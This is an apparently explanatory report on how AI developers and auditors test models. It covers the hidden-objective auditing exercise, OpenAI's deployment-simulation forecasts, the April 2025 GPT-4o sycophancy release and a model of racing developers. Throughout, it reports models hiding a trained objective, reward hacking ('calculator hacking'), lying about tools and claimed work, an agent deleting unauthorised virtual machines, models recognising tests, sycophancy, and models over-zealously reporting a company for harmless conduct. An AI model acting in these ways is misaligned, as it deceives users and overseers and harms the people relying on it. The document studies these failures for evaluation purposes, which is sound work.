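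The log also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A grader that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed this. But one success is weak evidence of how reliably the agent would succeed again, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that reviewers can miss things in logs of hundreds of millions of tokens.

Evaluators can also borrow other people's questions. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. The models faced tests that their developers hadn't written, but both companies still tested mostly for familiar problems, such as jailbreaks and made-up facts.

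None of these exercises shows how much the search missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting a known fault in a model. They trained it to exploit flaws in its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They invented the flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and described them in documents they added to the training data. The model even learned to exploit flaws that appeared only in these documents. They also trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

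Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it didn't find the objective.

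With only one team in the restricted group, the exercise can't separate the effect of access from the team's skill or luck. The other teams had training data containing documents that described the flaws the model exploited, an advantage that auditors of a real model would rarely have. All four teams also knew they were in an exercise with something to find, whereas an auditor who finds nothing wrong with a real model can't tell whether to keep looking.

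Anthropic later gave a similar problem to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

### Does more searching solve the problem?

The rise from 13% to 42% shows that more searching can help a lot when there is a known fault to find. But an auditor also needs a standard for what counts as a fault. In trials of Petri, some models tried to report a company for something harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Whether that is a fault depends on how much initiative the developer wants a model to take. Similarly, an auditor with no rule about security alerts could have read the Slack transcript and found nothing wrong.

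An automated judge can also apply a sensible standard badly. METR used AI models to analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, but the attacking agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A judge this credulous will miss bad behaviour when the model gives a plausible excuse for it.

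OpenAI acknowledges that what auditors find depends on their methods, access and resources, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI limited METR to a single week of the agents' activity and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. Testing one agent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, can cost tens of thousands of dollars, not counting the engineers' time.

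Evaluators' access is improving. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo plans to publish the questions it couldn't assess, which system cards rarely include.

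A longer search also doesn't measure how often a model fails. An auditor keeps changing the situation until something goes wrong, so finding ten failures instead of five may only mean that the auditor searched for twice as long.

Developers reply that they don't rely on any one method. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation during training and use, and automated auditing, and says that together they give stronger evidence than any one alone. That is surely right. For example, if fixed tests catch 60% of faults, observation and auditing each catch 50%, and the three methods miss faults independently, only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10% of faults go undetected.

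Different testing methods are unlikely to miss faults independently, for much the same reason that separately written programs failed on the same inputs. If 20% of faults are things that nobody at the company would count as wrong, at least 20% will get through, however many methods the company adds. Observation helps find faults that no tester would have imagined, such as calculator hacking, but somebody still has to recognise them as faults. Some of that evidence arrives only after release.

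Developers could estimate how many faults they have missed by comparing independent searches. Ecologists count wild animals this way, and software engineers have used the method to estimate how many bugs remain after an inspection. Suppose one team finds 40 faults in a model and a second team finds 30, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team therefore found 30% of the first team's faults. If it also found 30% of all the faults, there are about 100 in total. The teams have found 58 between them, so about 42 remain.

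This estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same places, because their findings will overlap more. A developer would therefore learn more from a second team whose background and threat models differ from those of its own staff, even if its staff were just as skilled.

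## Can replaying real conversations predict behaviour after release?

Replaying real conversations can often predict common misbehaviour in ordinary chats, though only roughly. It also spares evaluators from having to imagine every question, because users have already written them. Williams and colleagues developed a method of this kind, deployment simulation, at OpenAI, which published it in June 2026. They compared its forecasts with what the models did after release.

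### How the method works

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave when it replaces GPT-5.2. It takes recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 and uses software to remove anything that identifies the users. It then picks user messages at random, deletes the rest of the conversation after each one, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. If the chosen message is a complaint that GPT-5.2's spreadsheet formula didn't work, GPT-5.4 gets the original request, the formula and the complaint.

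An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't already track. The researchers add any important ones to their list and write grading instructions for each item. They then keep those instructions fixed, so that a later change in the results can't come from a change in the grading. An AI model uses them to label the replies. If it marks 20 in 100,000 as hateful, OpenAI forecasts 20 hateful replies per 100,000 after release.

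After the model is released, the same grader labels a sample of its real replies. The researchers check whether their list missed anything important, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories they tracked were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were ways of misleading users, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out conversations that had file attachments or came from ChatGPT Enterprise or the programming tool Codex, so the rates cover only part of how customers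 use OpenAI's models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day.

### What it predicted well

A developer deciding on a release may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI's system cards already reported a test for this called Challenging Prompts, made up of real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the replay simulation on disallowed content across three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 12 times and Challenging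 Prompts 7 times.

Only four of those 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, though the simulation got all four right. Three of the other test's six misses concerned extremism. None of the models had produced extremist content in response to that test's difficult prompts, so the test could not predict a change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the other test 7 out of 10. Still, a test on which every model gets full marks cannot show differences between them, and replaying ordinary conversations avoided this weakness.

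The method also forecasts the rates themselves. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
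| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools, meaning misreporting or inventing what a tool returned. The rate tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

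### Did it beat assuming that nothing changes?

Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour little better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have. A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies but produced extremist content in fewer than five. Any forecast that reflects this difference will correlate well with the real rates. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

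Williams and colleagues had registered a formal version of this comparison. If K of N replies misbehave and the forecast rate was p, the forecast's score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the real result less surprising. If 100,000 replies contained 35 cases of calculator hacking, the simulation's forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 would score about 386, while GPT-5.2's old rate of 11 per 100,000 would score about 330.

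The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few categories. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts offset its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

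The simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 when the rate changed less. But before release, a developer has only the forecasts to judge which rates will change. In eight categories, the forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In three of these (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose.

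A developer can partly fix that problem by simulating the old model too and comparing the two simulations. If the simulation always makes some behaviour look rarer than it is, the comparison largely cancels that bias. Williams and colleagues did this when they predicted the direction of change, which may be one reason those predictions were better than the forecasts of exact rates.

The evidence that the simulation predicts exact rates better than Challenging Prompts is also weaker than it first appears. The final p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers had corrected two mistakes in their inputs after seeing the results, so they don't treat this as confirmation. Both corrections made their own method look worse. The forecasts they registered before release were not significantly better than either Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13) or the old rates (p =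 0.64).

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. For example, it might enter 48 × 17 into the browser and then treat the result as something it had looked up. The answer could well be correct, but the user would be misled about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning rewards in training without doing what the developer wanted.

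When the researchers had GPT-5.1 reply to old GPT-5 conversations, their automated audit found calculator hacking. Replaying conversations has an advantage over just reading them, because the old conversations didn't have to contain this behaviour for GPT-5.1 to show it in its new replies. Evaluators also didn't have to think of it beforehand.

But OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking when it ran this audit, so the result shows only that the audit would have found it before release. Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1, which made it one of the easiest to find. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of how sensitive their audit is.

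The evidence would be much stronger if an audit had found an important fault nobody knew about, but none has so far. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers take this as support for their prediction that no new kind would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, which one retrospective success can't establish. At 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just under the limit would still occur almost 3,000 times a day.

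Researchers can find a behaviour and still forecast its rate badly. For GPT-5.4, they knew about calculator hacking and had a grader for it, but their forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Anyone who relied on it would have thought the problem had nearly disappeared, when it had become three times as common.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of the environment by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. They measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing those results with results from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations.

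Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 on the model's own conversations and 15 on the older ones. The simulated environment reduces the estimate to a third of the real rate, and using older conversations then raises it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the final forecast is half the real rate. Larger errors can cancel in the same way and leave a fairly accurate forecast.

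Without the environment errors, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. That is encouraging, because a developer can look for them before a release by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing the results with its real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, although several of the misaligned behaviour errors were too large to be explained by chance.

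The reassuring figure of 2.5 comes from two similar models in the same product. People probably asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence of how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

### Agents and simulated tools

Conversations are relatively easy to replay because most of what the model needs is in the text. Coding agent sessions are harder to replay because they may include hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems isn't a good solution, since it might delete something important during the test.

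OpenAI instead has another AI model simulate the tools' responses. At first, when GPT-5.4 was shown one real and one simulated ending of a task, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some online services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the endings apart.

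A simulated response can look real without leading to the same behaviour, so it is more important to check whether the simulation reproduces known rates of behaviour. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 redid tasks from its staff in simulation, the rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

Before releasing a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated its use by the company's staff and found more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of the staff's real work showed a rise of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI says such actions remained rare. The agreement between the simulation and the monitoring is probably the best sign that the method can work for agents, but it covers only one company's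 staff, and some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

The simulated tools may also fail less often than real ones. In an online discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one participant said that tool errors and unexpected file changes make models suspect a test. The participant suggested that this was why models suspected a test slightly less often in the basic simulation than in real use. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a simulator that leaves out too many of them will probably make an agent look safer than it is.

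### What outsiders can do with public conversations

External evaluators can't normally see a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private data. The method picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

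*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between the WildChat forecasts and the real rates. Ninety-five per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat and in real use, so an outsider with a suitable audit might have found it.

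Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for agentic behaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, than for the other categories. WildChat has few agentic conversations. In about two thirds of the sample, the user wrote only one or two messages, and 3% of the conversations were only a greeting, so the sample can't show much about an agent that works for hours.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning may be the only sign that a model is unsure.

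Because anyone can use WildChat, it can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and their ranking was almost identical there. This is surprising because Petri uses invented high-stakes situations, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the rare dangerous behaviour Petri is meant to find. They acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models.

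### What the method can't see

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million replies a day, a failure could happen almost 500 times a day and still be too rare to measure. A one-in-10-million failure probably wouldn't appear in a sample of a million, so OpenAI still needs red-teaming and targeted tests.

Old conversations also contain only what people thought worth asking an older model. If a new model can run a business or break into a network, users will give it tasks that nobody would have given its predecessor. Attackers will also write new jailbreaks for it, but a replay contains only the ones they wrote for the old model. Sheahan (2026) accepts in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

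The new model writes one reply in each conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If a model slowly became more willing to encourage a user's delusions over 50 replies, the simulation could miss it, because the conversation wouldn't contain the new model's own earlier concessions. Replaying several replies in a row didn't noticeably improve the estimates in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, but it might still matter for faults that develop only over a long conversation.

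The grading also depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. OpenAI counts a false statement as a fabricated fact if the model's reasoning indicates that it knows the statement isn't true. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning, the grader may report fewer fabricated facts even if nothing else has changed. This is already a concern, since OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra also recognises tests so often that Apollo Research said low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence either way, according to the news site Transformer. Replaying real conversations may reduce test recognition, but it doesn't make the model's reasoning easier to read.

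### Who has checked it

No one outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the experiment. OpenAI built the simulation, chose the categories, supplied the graders and holds the private conversations, and its researchers also did the WildChat study. Another developer could repeat the experiment on its own users' conversations, but an outside institute would need a developer's help.

Williams and colleagues report their failures in unusual detail, which makes their results easier to trust. The company's announcement is less balanced because it compares the simulation with the old rates only for behaviour that changed a lot, and it omits the paper's finding that there was no overall improvement.

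The method's main attraction is that anyone with the data can check a forecast after release. But OpenAI could not do this fairly for its next model, GPT-5.5. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts but warned that the system was "still experimental" and sometimes had significant biases. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the model's real rates. It says it will prioritise such comparisons in future system cards.

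## Why was the GPT-4o update of April 2025 released despite testers' doubts?

OpenAI released the update because its test scores were good and trial users liked it. The testers who had doubts could say little more than that the model felt slightly off, and none of the company's release tests measured what was wrong.

The fault was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one case reported by Bloomberg and cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

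OpenAI published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the much more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users quickly complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

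The old system prompt may have made the model's sycophancy worse. Fortune (2025) reported that a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have extracted the prompt and found an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI mentions no such instruction in either post and blames training.

### How training came to favour agreement

During post-training, reward signals score the model's answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

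Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people rate an answer when they read it, before they know whether the advice is good. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant can click thumbs-up immediately and may need a year to find out that it isn't. OpenAI said in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

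The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

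| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each move 20% of the weight to users' ratings, training still favors the candid answer with either change alone, but starts to favor flattery with both. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not give the actual weights, so nobody outside the company can check how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

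### What the decision-makers had in front of them

The most detailed outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. A version that staff called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers, and four employees said that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

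OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to test mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things, also looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

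Sycophancy was a missing question of the kind described earlier. The omission was odd because OpenAI's own Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The negative evidence came from the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model to see how it behaves. Some said the updated model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, sycophancy wasn't explicitly on the testers' list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

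### Why the numbers outweighed the testers

OpenAI's managers had to choose between measurements from many people and the impressions of a few testers. They had reasons to trust the measurements. A tester's taste can be idiosyncratic, and a company that cancelled an update whenever a tester disliked its tone would lose many good ones. OpenAI also expected this update to be fairly subtle.

But the A/B test was much weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, then judged it partly on the same kind of ratings. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both, so the test couldn't show that the training had gone wrong. Return visits have a similar problem, because someone whose chatbot confirms a delusion may well come back every day. A/B results are also averages, which can hide a small group of badly affected users when millions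 of others find the new version slightly nicer.

The testers' doubts were informative even though they were vague. As a made-up example, suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers object to 8 of those 10 and to 18 of the 90 good ones. They would be right in 8 of 26 objections, or about 31%. That's too low to justify cancelling every update they dislike, but it's three times the usual risk. A good A/B result wouldn't lower that risk if users like a sycophantic model at least as much as a good one. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

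OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it on the basis of subjective impressions alone. It could also have waited a few days and had testers write down the answers that bothered them. Someone could then have asked HH and the previous version a few hundred similar questions and counted how often each one flattered the user. With those counts, OpenAI would not have had to rely on instinct to overrule the A/B test.

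OpenAI's release rules made a delay less likely. Problems with personality did not formally block a release, and OpenAI used its tests of deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress than to stop launches. So even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the update unless OpenAI had also decided what score was too bad to release. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

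### Were the warnings clearer than OpenAI said?

The doubts within OpenAI were probably considerably more specific than "slightly off". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, found the update, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

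The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other. Sycophancy could have been missing from the official checklist while the people doing the checks were discussing it on Slack. The employees also spoke months later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong. The reporting doesn't establish whether the people who approved the release had read the channel.

OpenAI already knew about the problem when it chose to go back to GG, a version from late March. It described GG as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go further back because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with another that the company considered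 too flattering.

This also exposes a weakness in comparing each update only with the version before it. If every version is slightly more sycophantic than the last, each step can look acceptable while the total change becomes large. Measuring every version against the same fixed standard would show the total change.

### What the lawsuits allege

People who say ChatGPT harmed them or a relative have filed dozens of lawsuits, and several states have also sued. Many of the claims about internal warnings concern the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The parents of Adam Raine, for example, allege that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and made proper safety testing impossible, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Florida, which sued in June 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested the model for one week instead of months and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who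 wanted more time, as reported in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If true, these claims show how OpenAI handled an earlier release under pressure, but they aren't direct evidence about HH, which came out almost a year later.

Other claims concern OpenAI's commercial aims. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers for Lines, who attempted suicide in March, allege that OpenAI designed its updates to GPT-4o to increase engagement and emotional dependence. They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI wrote that about the April update, which came after his attempt. His conversations, if the complaint reports them accurately, are evidence that GPT-4o had serious problems before HH existed.

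According to PPC Land, Florida also treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o and cites OpenAI's statement. OpenAI admits there that the model became sycophantic, but the company says it did not intend this. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) further alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* stresses that these are allegations, not findings by a court. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built industry-leading protections for young people, that no system could be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards.

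### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

In its second post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing this based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to improve its A/B tests, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

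Later models seem to be better. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had made significant progress on sycophancy with GPT-5, according to Fortune (2025). That October, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but it still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report both studies and quote OpenAI as saying it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

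There is less evidence from 2026. In the April preprint with the simulated user Lee, GPT-5.2 Instant did far better than GPT-4o. This fits the earlier findings and covers a long conversation, which was GPT-5's weak point at Stanford. But a model that handles one simulated crisis well might still flatter people about everyday things, such as their business plans. The lawsuits of 2026 can't settle this, because they don't measure how often current models flatter people.

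Better models also don't prove that OpenAI fixed its decision-making, since it might just have trained GPT-5 differently. Testing the promise would take another update with excellent scores and uneasy testers, and outsiders would know OpenAI had kept it only if the company disclosed that it had held the update back.

### How much did competition matter?

Commercial measures clearly influenced the choice of HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and that HH did well on it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told them that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

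That defence is partly right. People do return to useful products, so a manager who approved HH could have sincerely believed it was better for users. A company without rivals could have made the same mistake if it had relied on the same A/B test.

The clearest evidence of competitive pressure dates from October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that the incentive to please users remained after the April episode, but not that it was the deciding factor in the release of HH six months earlier.

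Neither OpenAI's posts nor the Times investigation mentions a rival's launch or a deadline that ruled out a delay in April. Internal messages from that week could show whether anyone proposed waiting and what reason they were given for going ahead. The lawsuits may eventually make them public.

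## How does competition affect the time given to testing and the decision to release?

Competition makes waiting more expensive, so it gives developers a reason to test for less time and to release models they have doubts about. But a developer without rivals would also lose money by waiting, and other people would still bear most of the harm from a bad release.

### What a week of testing is worth

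Suppose a developer could spend one more week testing a model that is ready for release. (The figures here are invented.) The delay would cost the developer $100 million in lost sales. The extra tests would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.5 percentage points, because they might find a fault that the developer could fix. The expected saving is 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million, which is five times the cost of waiting.

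But the developer wouldn't pay for most of that harm. Victims may be unable to prove what caused it, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If the developer expects to bear 5% of the harm, the week of testing is worth only $25 million to it, so it loses $75 million by waiting. The week would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least 20% of the harm.

Testing usually finds less in later weeks. If each week lowers the risk by half as much as the week before, the second, third and fourth weeks are worth $250 million, $125 million and $62.5 million to society. At a cost of $100 million a week, society would want three weeks of testing and the developer would want none.

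The delay's cost to society is not exactly $100 million. If customers buy from a rival in the meantime, the rival gains much of what the developer loses. But people who would have benefited from the new model have to wait for it.

Rivals make delay more expensive for a developer. Without them, most customers would buy the model a week later, so the delay might cost only $20 million, and even a developer that bore only 5% of the harm would run the tests. Rivals can also make waiting less useful. If there is a 60% chance that somebody else's model would cause the same disaster anyway, the week of testing lowers the overall risk by only 0.2 percentage points, and its value to society falls to $200 million.

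### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk rivals might push one another to take when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

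A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

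se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. With µ = 1, their formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
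| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, their knowledge of each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are known, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity (s = lead/e). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. Public leaderboards may therefore increase the risk, because they show developers how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

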